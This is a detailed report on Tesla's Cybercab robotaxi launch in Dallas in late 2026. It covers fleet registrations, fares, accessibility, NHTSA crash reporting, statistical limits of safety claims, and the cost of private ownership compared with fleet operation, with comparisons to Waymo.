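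If Tesla stopped its taxis from using freeways because of a known fault, it would probably stop customers' Cybercabs too, since the fault would be just as dangerous in them. A pause like Waymo's could turn an owner's 20-minute freeway commute into a much longer trip on city streets, or make it impossible if the service area had no other route.

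## Cybercab rides open in Dallas on November 19

Tesla began carrying passengers in Cybercabs in Dallas on Thursday, November 19, during the second week of Waymo's freeway pause. The cars joined the Model Ys that had operated there since April, and riders book both through the same app. Kothari gives no fleet size, hours or fares for the Dallas Cybercabs, so the existing Model Y service is the best guide to all three.

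If Tesla assigns cars in Dallas as it does in Austin, riders cannot insist on a Cybercab, but they are most likely to get one when traveling alone or with one other person. A group of three needs a Model Y.

### The Model Y service since April

Tesla announced on April 18 that its Robotaxi service was "now rolling out in Dallas & Houston" and posted video of cars with nobody in the front seats, according to The Dallas Express' *Tesla Launches Unsupervised Robotaxi Service In Dallas* (2026). The service ran from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. and covered central neighborhoods and the wealthy enclave of Highland Park, FOX 4's *Tesla Robotaxi launches in Dallas* reported. Dallas Innovates put the service's northern limit at Northwest Highway.

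Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) put Houston's first zone at about 24 square miles and Dallas's at about the same, while InsideEVs gave around 30 for each city. Both figures are less than a tenth of Dallas's area. Tesla may well have enlarged the Dallas zone by November, and it may not let Cybercabs use all of it, since in Austin it first confined them to part of the city.

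Tesla's introductory fares were about half those of its competitors, according to Dallas Innovates' *Tesla Launches Robotaxis in Dallas and Houston*. EVwire described an early 2.25-mile trip that cost $6.15, against about $13.93 with Waymo. The Dallas Express' *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Gains Ground In Dallas As Texas Driverless Race Grows* reported that riders later logged 29 Dallas trips on Robotaxi Tracker, with an average fare of $9.81 and length of 4.3 miles. That works out to about $2.28 a mile. All these fares are for Model Ys, from months when Tesla was trying to attract its first customers, so a Cybercab rider in December could have paid more or less.

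Since November 11, the Model Ys in Dallas have run around the clock with no safety driver, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). On that date, Tesla may have filled the four-hour gap in its old timetable or stopped having employees drive at some hours.

By October 18, Tesla's Dallas cars had driven 608,130 miles without a safety monitor, more than in any other city except Austin. If they drove nearly all of those miles after the April launch, they averaged a combined 3,300 miles or so a day. At 100 to 150 miles a day per car, that would have taken 22 to 33 cars. The fleet was presumably smaller than that at first and larger by October, but it had only dozens of cars in its first six months.

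### Gold cars in a parking lot

Residents saw Cybercabs in Dallas well before rides opened. On October 8, a Tesla news site published photographs of dozens of them parked at the company's Dallas robotaxi hub, according to K-Fox 95.5's *Those Gold Teslas in Dallas Could Be a Sign of What's Next*. Two days later, Elluswamy indicated that Dallas would be the next city but gave no date. CultureMap Dallas' *Tesla’s driverless Cybercabs are preparing to hit the roads in Dallas* (2026) quoted him only as saying "soon". On Tesla's earnings call later that month, he told investors that the Dallas service would start in November.

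People also reported seeing the cars on area roads. On November 14, an X user posted that more than 50 Cybercabs with Robotaxi badges were in Dallas and that some appeared to have the Starlink hardware that Tesla had promised in September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla Cybercab Launch in Dallas Looks Days Away as 50+ Units Arrive* (2026).

Elluswamy's forecast was right to the month, a better record than Musk's. It was also much easier to make, because the cars were already parked in the city.

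### Waymo, Avride and Zoox

Dallas already had two fully driverless options, Tesla's Model Ys and Waymo, although the local radio station KBEC reported in *Tesla’s Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Is Headed to Dallas* that the Cybercab would be the first in North Texas.

Waymo is the better established of the two companies in Dallas. It began taking riders from a waiting list in February and had carried nearly 150,000 riders by August 4, when it opened the service to everyone, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). It was also testing driverless cars at the terminals of Love Field, the airport closest to downtown, and planned to begin driverless tests on Dallas freeways. Waymo had never offered freeway rides in Dallas, so its freeway pause in November didn't change the existing service, but it has probably delayed the start of those rides.

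CBS News' *Driverless taxi company Zoox to begin testing in Dallas* lists University Park, Highland Park, Oak Lawn and South Dallas among the areas Waymo wanted to serve. Tesla's first zone overlapped with the northern areas on that list. It ran north from downtown, so it would have missed South Dallas, a poorer part of the city where a cheap ride might be especially useful.

Uber also offers rides in Dallas through a partnership with Avride, a driverless car developer based in Austin. In April, Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks manual controls, was still preparing to enter the city.

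Tesla's own service in Fort Worth, about 30 miles to the west, opened on November 2 with a much bigger zone than Dallas had in April. The zone covers roughly 145 square miles, including all or parts of Fort Worth and six smaller cities around it, according to CultureMap Fort Worth's *Driverless Tesla Robotaxis are now cruising on Fort Worth streets* (2026). None of the six is in the suburbs between Fort Worth and Dallas, so a passenger probably cannot ride from one city to the other. The Fort Worth service also uses only Model Ys, so a Cybercab could not make the trip.

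### Families and disabled riders

Tesla bans children under 13 from every Robotaxi, so parents cannot take young children in either the Cybercab or the five-seat Model Y. The Cybercab also lacks the standard anchor points for child seats, so a booster seat must be secured with the seat belt.

The two-seat layout is more inconvenient for families with teenagers. Tesla lets teenagers ride only as guests, so a parent with two teenagers needs a Model Y, because ordering two Cybercabs would leave one teenager alone in the second car. Two parents with two teenagers could take two Cybercabs, but they would pay a second fare.

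According to Tesla, the Cybercab's trunk can take one small folded wheelchair. That works for someone who can fold the chair, lift it into the trunk and walk a few steps to the door. Someone who cannot walk would have to get into the seat first, with nobody there to put the chair away. A taxi driver normally does this. A companion could do it, but would take the only other seat. Many powered wheelchairs don't fold, and some weigh more than the trunk's 220-pound limit.

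The car could still be very useful to people whose disability stops them driving but not walking. Chris Justl, head of the Epilepsy Foundation Texas, called driverless cars "a transformational step forward for the epilepsy community" in Waymo's August announcement. The foundation is a Waymo partner and Justl was praising Waymo, but the argument applies equally to a Cybercab. Tesla's rules allow service animals, so blind riders can bring a guide dog, though it would have to share a footwell or take a second passenger's space.

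### The reaction in Dallas

Texas bars Dallas from regulating the Cybercabs and had already turned down the city's requests for more information.

Dallas police can still enforce traffic law against a Cybercab as they can against any other car. Residents can report dangerous driving to TxDMV online, but the department looks for serious injury, so phoning Tesla or the police will probably work better for a blocked driveway.

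Local radio coverage was more curious than hostile. K-Fox's writer thought she was "up for" a ride, while KBEC raised practical questions about safety and comfort and asked its listeners whether they would get in. Neither station surveyed anyone, so their coverage is weak evidence of opinion in the city.

There is also little public evidence about how the Cybercabs performed between the launch and December 5. Early Model Y riders in April described smooth, assertive driving with some navigation quirks, and EVwire found no major incidents in Dallas or Houston in the first 48 hours. Tesla's cars had been driving on Dallas streets for seven months when the Cybercab launched, so it had an easier start than a completely new service would have. Two weeks of rides are still far too few to show whether serious crashes are rare.

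### 1,107 on the list, 518 on the road

On November 26, Thanksgiving Day, Tesla added 285 Cybercabs to its Texas fleet list, the most in a single day so far, bringing the total to 1,107, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026). Hale (2026) noted in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that riders had logged only 518 of them.

The 1,107 cars are those Tesla has listed as "active", meaning for commercial use, on TxDMV's system. Each company with a state authorization keeps its own list there and adds or deletes cars itself. Press reports usually call the cars "registered", but the list is separate from the ordinary registration and title that every driverless car in Texas also needs. An active car may be carrying passengers, or it may be parked, waiting for a charger, a repair or a launch date.

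The table shows how the list has grown since it began in May, when Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported the first official count.

| Date in 2026 | Cybercabs | All Teslas | Waymos |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 0 | 42 | 577 |
| Early September, Austin launch | 45 | 420 | No figure |
| November 17, before that day's additions | 573 | 1,306 | 1,321 |
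| November 17, after them | 773 | 1,507 | 1,321 |
| November 26 | 1,107 | No figure | No figure |

The number of Cybercabs listed in Texas stayed at 573 from late October until 3:45 p.m. on November 17, when Tesla added 200 at once. A fleet on the road doesn't grow that abruptly, so the jump only shows when someone at Tesla updated the list. Still, the timing, two days before the Dallas launch, suggests that many of the 200 were meant for Dallas. The additions also put Tesla back ahead of Waymo as the company with the most driverless cars listed in the state. That is a sign of how fast Tesla is building Cybercabs, but it doesn't mean Tesla was giving more rides.

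The list also doesn't show whether a car has an employee on board. In May, it included 317 vehicles from Avride, 47 from Nuro and 35 from Zoox, according to Quartz (2026), and an owner may still be testing a listed car with a person at the wheel. A Cybercab normally has no steering wheel, but an employee can still ride in it.

The riders' count is too low, because it includes only cars that somebody noticed and logged, and so misses cars that work at quiet hours or in quiet districts. It may also include a few that people saw on test drives. The 285 cars from Thanksgiving had been on the list for only three days when Hale's article appeared, so people had little time to spot them. Without them the list had 822 Cybercabs, and 518 is 63 percent of that. Tesla probably had between 500 and 800 Cybercabs in use in Texas at the end of November.

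Dallas's share is harder to work out. The parking lot sightings suggest at least 50 cars. If Tesla also sent all 200 of the November 17 additions there, it could have had about 250 at the launch. The number that carried passengers in the first few days was probably closer to 50 than 250, since Tesla had at most 45 when it opened in Austin. Most of the cars outside Dallas were presumably in Austin, where Tesla claimed in October to have more than 300 in service. KBEC noted that nobody had independently verified that figure.

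The list will not help count private sales because it covers only cars under a state authorization, which a customer's own Cybercab does not need.

### Miami, then Las Vegas and Arizona

Tesla plans to add the Cybercab in Miami in December, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a report on the December 3 shareholder meeting. Musk said Las Vegas and Arizona would come next. As of December 4, Cybercabs were carrying passengers only in Austin and Dallas.

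In Miami, as in Dallas, Tesla would be adding the Cybercab to a city where its Model Ys already operated. That makes December plausible, though Tesla had less than four weeks left. Las Vegas and Arizona are less certain because Tesla missed its midyear target for both and still has no driverless rides in either, so it would have to open the service there as well as introduce the car.

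## What the safety evidence shows

Tesla plans to start Cybercab rides in Miami on December 10, but its safety record is much shorter than Waymo's. Outsiders who want to judge either company's cars have to combine the crash reports that NHTSA requires with the mileage each company chooses to publish.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA first ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems in 2021. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, names the manufacturers and operators that must report. It covers crashes on publicly accessible roads if the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

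A company must report a crash within five days of learning that someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must still report a crash if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A minor crash in which another car hits a robotaxi, such as a tap at a red light, may therefore go unreported.

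Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account. Tesla used to request redactions, so outsiders could see that a crash had happened but not how it happened. The accounts of its robotaxi crashes became public in 2026, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes some of them.

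The order does not require companies to report mileage, and NHTSA declined to add that requirement in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May. NHTSA uses the reports to detect defects early, not to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons of companies, and it can request mileage when it investigates. Anyone calculating a crash rate therefore has to divide the federal crash count by the company's own mileage figure.

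### Tesla's miles

Elluswamy told investors on July 22 that Tesla's cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Six weeks later Tesla put the total at 1 million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). It was nearly 2 million by the end of September, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a persistent critic of Tesla.

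On December 2, Tesla announced on X that its robotaxis had passed 10 million "autonomous miles". Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether the figure included supervised trips or testing before paid rides began. Tesla's earlier totals covered only unsupervised driving, so the new one may not be comparable.

The 10 million miles are best treated as the upper limit of Tesla's driverless experience, because some of them may have been supervised. If all were driverless, Tesla's cars drove about 8 million of them in the 63 days after September 30, or 127,000 a day, up from about 37,000 a day in September. That is possible, since the fleet grew quickly that autumn and 1,000 cars averaging 127 miles a day would be enough. But most of the fleet would have had to be in heavy use almost every day, and supervised miles are a simpler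 explanation for at least part of the increase.

### Tesla's crashes

Motorhead counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data from July 2025 through September 2026. The table divides them by whether a safety monitor was on board.

| Tesla robotaxis | Reported crashes | Crashes with an injury | Crashes with a hospital visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a monitor | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Driverless | 24 | 1 | 1 |

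The count lists no deaths. The 24 driverless crashes all happened in May or later, nine of them by the end of July. Elluswamy's claim of "zero notable incidents" therefore depends largely on how he defines "notable".

Twenty-four crashes in about 2 million miles is one every 83,000 miles. Motorhead argues the record is getting worse because monthly crashes rose from three between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage also rose. If Tesla's cars drove at a steady pace between its July and September announcements, they covered about 450,000 miles in August, or one crash every 50,000 miles. In September they drove about a million, or one crash every 170,000 miles. The driverless crash rate appears to have improved, though some September crashes may have reached NHTSA late.

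Cybercabs were involved in eight reported crashes, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four of the cars were driverless and crashed in Austin. The other four had a steering wheel, pedals and a human supervisor, and crashed in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah. The driverless cars' crashes are probably among the 24 in the table, but it is unclear whether the count of 43 includes those of the supervised test cars.

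Most of the incidents were minor. One Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 miles an hour, another crossed a sidewalk and drove off the curb at 3 miles an hour, and other drivers hit two more. The fastest crash, at 53 miles an hour in Florida, involved a supervised car, and the report lists the injuries as unknown.

The press accounts conflict over injuries. Loynds describes a 5-mile-an-hour crash in Austin that sent someone to the hospital with a minor injury, while Webtekno's Turkish article *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says both Cybercab injury crashes happened in faster tests with a driver. Webtekno's account fits the table better, because the table allows for only one driverless crash with a hospital visit, and that crash probably involved a Model Y in Dallas.

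Five of the 43 crashes involved remote driving. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before a Tesla employee took over remotely. Engadget reported that one of these employees drove a car up a curb and into a metal fence in July 2025 with a monitor on board. Motorhead found no crashes under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021.

Loynds observes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this is bound to be true because a takeover that goes well produces no crash report. Nobody outside Tesla can tell whether remote driving is dangerous without knowing the total number of takeovers. Still, five crashes at 10 miles an hour or less suggest that remote driving is harder than it appears.

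### Why raw crash rates mislead

In February, Fortune (2026) cited an Electrek estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as human drivers. The estimate was based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. Most of those cars had human monitors, who prevent some crashes, so the software might have done worse on its own.

The comparison with humans has a bigger problem, which works in the opposite direction. Robotaxi companies must report scrapes that a human driver would never report, while most figures for human drivers come from the police or insurers. IIHS researchers judged that only 22 percent of the federal reports they examined on Level 4 vehicles described a crash that a reasonable person would or might have reported to police. If that share held for Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would meet that standard, or one every 260,000 miles, which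 is close to the human rate that the "nearly four times" comparison implies. Tesla's true share could be higher or lower.

Severity labels can also mislead. NHTSA's data lists the September case in Dallas as a minor injury with hospitalization. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour near a work zone, and one of its two riders later said they had sought medical care.

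The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reports that in June a speeding SUV swerved across two lanes in Scottsdale, Arizona, and rear-ended a Waymo that was waiting at a red light. The SUV's driver was seriously injured, so this counts as a serious-injury crash for Waymo.

Crash rates also depend on where and when cars drive. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, though the crashes happen at higher speeds. A company could lower its crash rate by driving more freeway miles, without improving its software. Driving less in rain, darkness or heavy traffic could also lower it. A company that keeps its cars off difficult streets avoids some risks that human drivers have to take.

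Remote help is harder to adjust for. If a remote assistant stops a car from making a bad turn, the mile still appears as safe in the crash data. That is fair when judging the service as a whole, but it makes the data weaker evidence of how the software would drive if help were slow or unavailable.

Crash data also omits dangerous driving that hurts no one, such as Waymo's entries into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. The petitioner supplied three video links, and the notice lists no crashes, though regularly speeding past schools would be dangerous even without one. NHTSA opened its review on October 9 to decide whether to grant the petition and has not found the allegation to be true.

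### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo has far more miles to study than Tesla. Through June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla, though Tesla had just driven more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week.

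Waymo says its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes over that distance than comparable human drivers, 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Sataua (2026) reports these figures in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, along with MIT researcher Reimer's objection that the software behind them keeps changing.

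The best independent check is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). The researchers took robotaxi crashes from the federal reports and human drivers' crashes from state databases of police reports. To make the two sets comparable, they read the account of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They took mileage from Waymo's own figures and regional Federal Highway Administration data.

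Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They were 91 percent less likely to rear-end another vehicle and 40 percent less likely to be rear-ended. The 91 percent figure is especially persuasive because the rear driver is usually at fault in these crashes.

The 68 and 82 percent figures are compatible because one covers crashes worth reporting to police and the other covers injuries. The IIHS method is weakened by its reliance on the researchers' judgment of accounts that the companies wrote, and on mileage figures from Waymo. Teoh and colleagues also say that reading every account will become unsustainable as fleets grow. People fail to report many crashes that they should, so the police data probably understates how often humans crash, which would make Waymo look worse by comparison.

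The human benchmark is also an average that includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, and old cars with worn brakes. A fleet that beats this average is good for public safety, but a careful, sober driver in a new car might also do much better than average. Reimer told Sataua that robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand, because people expect robots to outperform humans.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on ordinary streets. That evidence does not apply to the Cybercab, which has different sensors, software and remote support. Tesla says customers using supervised Full Self-Driving have far fewer major collisions than other drivers, but those cars have a human ready to take over, so this does not show that the Cybercab is safe either.

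### What 10 million miles can prove

The most favorable case for Tesla is that all of its 10 million miles were driverless and nobody died. This has not been established, because the published crash counts stop in September.

If deaths happen at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so with no deaths in 10 million miles, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3 in 10 million, or 30 per 100 million miles. The US rate is just over one per 100 million, so 10 million miles without a death could not rule out a rate more than 25 times the national average.

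Deaths are rare even among human drivers. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, average drivers would have about a 90 percent chance of driving 10 million miles without a death. A fleet five times as deadly would still have a 58 percent chance. Tesla would need about 270 million miles with no deaths to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no deadlier than the national average. With one death, it would need about 430 million.

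If we count only the 2 million miles that the crash data covers, the upper bound rises to 150 deaths per 100 million miles. We can infer almost nothing about the Cybercab's fatality rate from the absence of deaths so far, and the high bound doesn't mean the car is likely to be that dangerous.

More common types of crash can show much sooner whether Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers on the same streets have two injury crashes per million miles, an illustrative rate. They would have about 20 over 10 million miles. If Tesla's cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of their having 12 or fewer over that distance would be below 5 percent. Tesla had one driverless injury crash in its first 2 million miles, compared with an expected four. Cars only as safe as human drivers would do that well by luck about 9 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging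 but not conclusive.

Airbag deployments are an even clearer test than injuries, because the car records each deployment, whereas a rider may decide weeks later that their neck hurts. If human drivers had one such crash per million miles, 3 million miles without any would be enough to show that Tesla's cars did better. NHTSA's reports include airbag deployments, so the main thing missing is a clear mileage figure. Tesla could provide one by publishing driverless miles each month, by city and car model.

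### What private ownership could change

All this evidence comes from cars the companies run themselves. A private Cybercab would use similar software, but its owner would decide where to park it and how often to wash it.

Cleaning matters because the Cybercab relies entirely on cameras to see the road. Fleet staff can wipe the lenses and check for damage whenever a car returns to the depot. An owner might leave mud on a camera for a week or miss a stone chip in the glass in front of one. The subscription includes maintenance, so owners have less reason to put off repairs, but they still have to arrange them. The software could refuse to drive with a blocked camera, which would be safer as long as it detected the problem before the trip and didn't strand the car partway.

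In home garages and on driveways, low-speed collisions with walls, bicycles and small children are a greater concern than freeway crashes. The unfinished rescue software that Levin reported suggests that Tesla is still working on how the car drives in such places. However, an owner who uses the same car every day may notice a strange noise or that the car has started braking late, which a passenger new to the car would probably miss on a ten-minute ride.

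Private sales could make crash reporting less complete. The federal order does not require individual owners to report crashes, so Tesla would have to report them whenever it learned of one from any source, including a complaint or a news story. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that makers of driver-assistance systems may not hear about a crash in a privately owned car unless the owner contacts them. The Cybercab's data connection should alert Tesla to any serious impact, but it is less certain to reveal a scrape in an underground garage or an injury that a passenger mentions only to an insurer.

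The order would not cover some private crashes. It applies only on publicly accessible roads, so it would exclude a Cybercab that hits a child's bicycle on its owner's driveway. It may also exclude a crash that happens after an owner has been moving a stuck car with the on-screen emergency mode for more than 30 seconds, because the driving system may no longer count as engaged. Tesla's crash rate could then appear to improve as more cars are sold to private buyers, even if the cars were no safer. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would be a good time to close these gaps and require separate figures for private cars.

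The first sales will probably produce too few crashes to show whether private cars are more dangerous than fleet cars. If 20 owners each traveled 12,000 miles a year, their cars would cover 240,000 miles. At the driverless fleet's raw rate of one reported crash every 83,000 miles, they would have about three crashes, mostly minor. Tesla could learn more from how often those cars run with dirty cameras, miss maintenance or need a rescue, because such problems should appear well before there are enough crashes to compare.

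## Private ownership or company fleets

If Tesla keeps to its current plan, private buyers will own only a small share of the Cybercabs it builds. According to Hogan, Musk told investors on October 21 that the car was mainly for selling "transport as a service", and that the Model 3, Model Y and Roadster were the Teslas people would want to own. Private sales are due to start with a small pilot in December, and on December 3 Musk said they would grow in 2027. The current plan nearly reverses his 2016 plan, which relied mainly on customers' cars.

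Hogan had always found the old plan odd. A taxi business has to charge, clean and repair its cars and match them to demand, so he thinks dedicated taxis, which Tesla's competitors use, make sense. Musk now seems to agree, at least in part. An investor who wanted to own a Cybercab asked about it at the December meeting, and Musk answered that "the taxi life is a hard life" because passengers sometimes do unpleasant things in the cars, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. He also described a future network that owners could join and leave, which he compared to Uber and Airbnb, but gave no start date.

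### The target of two million cars

Musk has said that Tesla plans to eventually have two million Cybercabs in the United States. Kothari advises skepticism, given Tesla's record on ambitious targets. At the production line's stated capacity of about 125,000 cars a year, Tesla would need 16 years to build that many, and the first cars would wear out long before the last were built.

Tesla intends to end Cybertruck production at its Texas factory by mid-2027 to make room for more Cybercabs, according to *Tesla to wind down Cybertruck production at Texas factory next year* (Revell, 2026). The Cybertruck line can also build more than 125,000 vehicles a year, according to Tesla's third-quarter results, as reported in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). If Tesla used all of that capacity for Cybercabs, it could build two million in about eight years. It would first have to install new equipment,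 because it builds the Cybercab by a different process.

In the long term, Musk wants the factory to finish a Cybercab every 10 seconds, and perhaps eventually every five, but he set no date for this. A line running nonstop at the 10-second rate would build 3.2 million cars a year, about 25 times the present capacity, and would reach two million in under eight months.

### What Tesla gains by selling the car

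A sale brings in cash immediately, but Tesla doesn't need it yet. The company held $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, after capital spending of $4.7 billion that quarter. Assuming a Cybercab costs $20,000 to build, a full year's production at current capacity would cost $2.5 billion. Selling 1,000 cars to private buyers would bring in about $30 million, less than 0.1 percent of Tesla's reserves.

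Capital would matter much more at the scale Musk wants. Two million cars at $20,000 each would cost $40 billion, and Tesla also has to pay for a chip plant and a humanoid robot factory. If private buyers took half the cars, Tesla would have $20 billion less tied up in its fleet, and the buyers would bear the depreciation on their cars.

Private sales could also help where a taxi fleet is thin. In a quiet suburb, a company has to leave cars idle for much of the day so that a rider can get one within minutes. Waymo's coverage is uneven. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg breakdown that put more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area and a little over 50 in Orlando. That is roughly 3.6 cars per square mile of service area in the Bay Area and about one in Orlando.

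An owner in an area with few robotaxis would always have a car available. Neighbors would benefit only if Tesla let the owner carry passengers. The pilot is a poor test of the benefit of ownership in such areas, because Tesla is starting private sales in Austin, where it appears to have more robotaxis than anywhere else.

### Waymo's fleet-only model

Waymo owns its cars and sells rides. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026), it had about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities in October 2026 and aimed for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The targets come from unnamed people who spoke to the news site Semafor, and meeting the first would require doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. According to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Waymo gives more than half a million paid rides a week,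 or about 18 per car per day.

Waymo does not publish the cost of its cars. In 2021 John Krafcik, then its chief executive, told the German magazine Manager Magazin that a fully equipped car cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which sold for a little over $100,000. The newest system has fewer cameras and lidar units, so it may be cheaper, but a Waymo car probably still costs a good deal more than a Cybercab. At $100,000 each, the 16,000 cars Waymo wants to add by the end of 2027 would cost $1.6 billion.

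Waymo can afford that, having raised $16 billion from investors earlier in 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed another $5 billion in the autumn. Whether its revenue can cover its costs is less clear. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. The division includes other ventures, and part of the loss comes from spending on research and expansion, so these figures don't show whether an ordinary Waymo ride makes money.

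Waymo controls the condition of its cars because it owns them. They return to depots, where staff can clean, charge and inspect them. Waymo can also keep its cars on streets it has mapped and send its own crews to fetch one that gets stuck. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, the company could stop freeway rides in its other markets the same day without taking freeway driving away from owners who had paid for it.

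Waymo's cars also need frequent help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzes the company's filings with the state's utilities commission and finds 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter, about 4 for every 100 rides or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles. At that rate, a private Cybercab that traveled 12,000 miles a year would need help about 59 times, more than once a week. Most of these stops are probably brief, and Tesla's rate could be quite different. But owners would notice the stops, and Tesla would need staff to handle them wherever its customers live.

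### The agreement with Toyota

Waymo's business is fleet-only today, but the company has not ruled out private ownership. In April 2025 it announced a preliminary agreement with Toyota to explore a partnership, which included work on using Waymo's technology in privately owned cars. A few days earlier, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told investors that personal ownership was a future possibility.

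The agreement has not led to a car that the public can buy. In an account of Waymo's expansion, Stumpf names Hyundai and Geely as the manufacturers the company will rely on, and both are building robotaxis. Hyundai says it plans to make "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5s for Waymo. A Toyota with Waymo's system would probably keep a steering wheel, so its owner could still drive beyond the area Waymo had mapped. Waymo would have to decide who cleans the sensors and who rescues the car.

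### One hour a day against ten

The economic argument for fleets is that a taxi spreads its costs over many more hours of use than a private car does. Suppose one Cybercab carries its owner for an hour a day and another carries paying riders for ten. If both average 15 miles an hour, which is typical of city traffic, the owner travels 5,475 miles a year and the taxi's riders travel 54,750.

The taxi also has to drive to each pickup and back to the depot. In California, Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9 percent of their miles in the third quarter. At that rate, the taxi would drive about 105,000 miles a year in total. The owner's car is assumed to make no empty trips.

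The comparison uses these other assumptions:

- The private car lasts ten years, and the taxi lasts 300,000 miles. Neither has any resale value.
- The owner pays the $299 monthly fee, which includes upkeep and remote help. The taxi bears the same charge for software and data, about $249 a month, plus 5 cents a mile for upkeep.
- One remote assistant, at $30 an hour, is on duty around the clock for every 43 taxis, which was Waymo's ratio in February.
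- Depot staff spend 40 minutes a day on each taxi at $30 an hour, and its parking space costs $5 a day. The owner spends $20 a month on cleaning.
- Insurance costs $2,000 a year for the owner and $10,000 for the taxi. Electricity costs 3 cents a mile.

The table leaves out interest, taxes, home parking, advertising and the cost of running a company.

| Yearly cost | Owner's car, 1 hour a day | Taxi, 10 hours a day with riders |
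|---|---|---|
| Wear on the car | $3,000 | $10,500 |
| Software and data | $3,600, with upkeep and remote help | $3,000 |
| Tires and maintenance | In the fee | $5,300 |
| Remote staff | In the fee | $6,100 |
| Cleaning and depot | $200 | $9,100 |
| Electricity | $200 | $3,200 |
| Insurance | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $9,000 | $47,200 |
| Cost per mile with a rider | $1.64 | $0.86 |

The taxi costs about half as much per mile ridden as the owner's car, even though it drives nearly half its miles empty. This assumes it carries riders for ten hours a day. At five hours, its cost rises to $1.38 a mile, and at four it is $1.63, about the same as the owner's. Ten hours is optimistic, since Waymo's 18 rides a day per car, at the California average of 4.25 miles each, come to about five hours at 15 miles an hour.

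The owner's cost per mile depends just as much on how many hours the car is used. Someone who used it for two hours a day would pay about 84 cents a mile, slightly less than the busy taxi costs to run. At one hour a day, cutting the monthly fee to Musk's preferred $115 would lower the owner's cost to $1.24 a mile.

Other changes have less effect. If the taxi drove only 8 percent of its miles empty, its cost would fall by 15 cents to 71 cents a mile. Doubling the remote staff would add 11 cents. Replacing the Cybercab with a $100,000 car would raise the cost to $1.31 a mile, if the car stayed busy for ten hours a day.

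Fares, however, can be well above the company's costs. Riders who logged trips in Tesla's Dallas Model Ys paid an average of about $2.28 a mile. At that fare, a Cybercab carrying riders five hours a day would bring in about $25,000 a year more than the costs in the table. If the car costs $20,000 to build, a private sale would bring Tesla a profit of perhaps $10,000 up front and then $3,588 a year in fees, from which Tesla has to pay for upkeep and support. Tesla therefore has good reason to keep a car wherever it can find enough riders. Selling becomes more attractive when riders are scarce or competition has pushed fares down.

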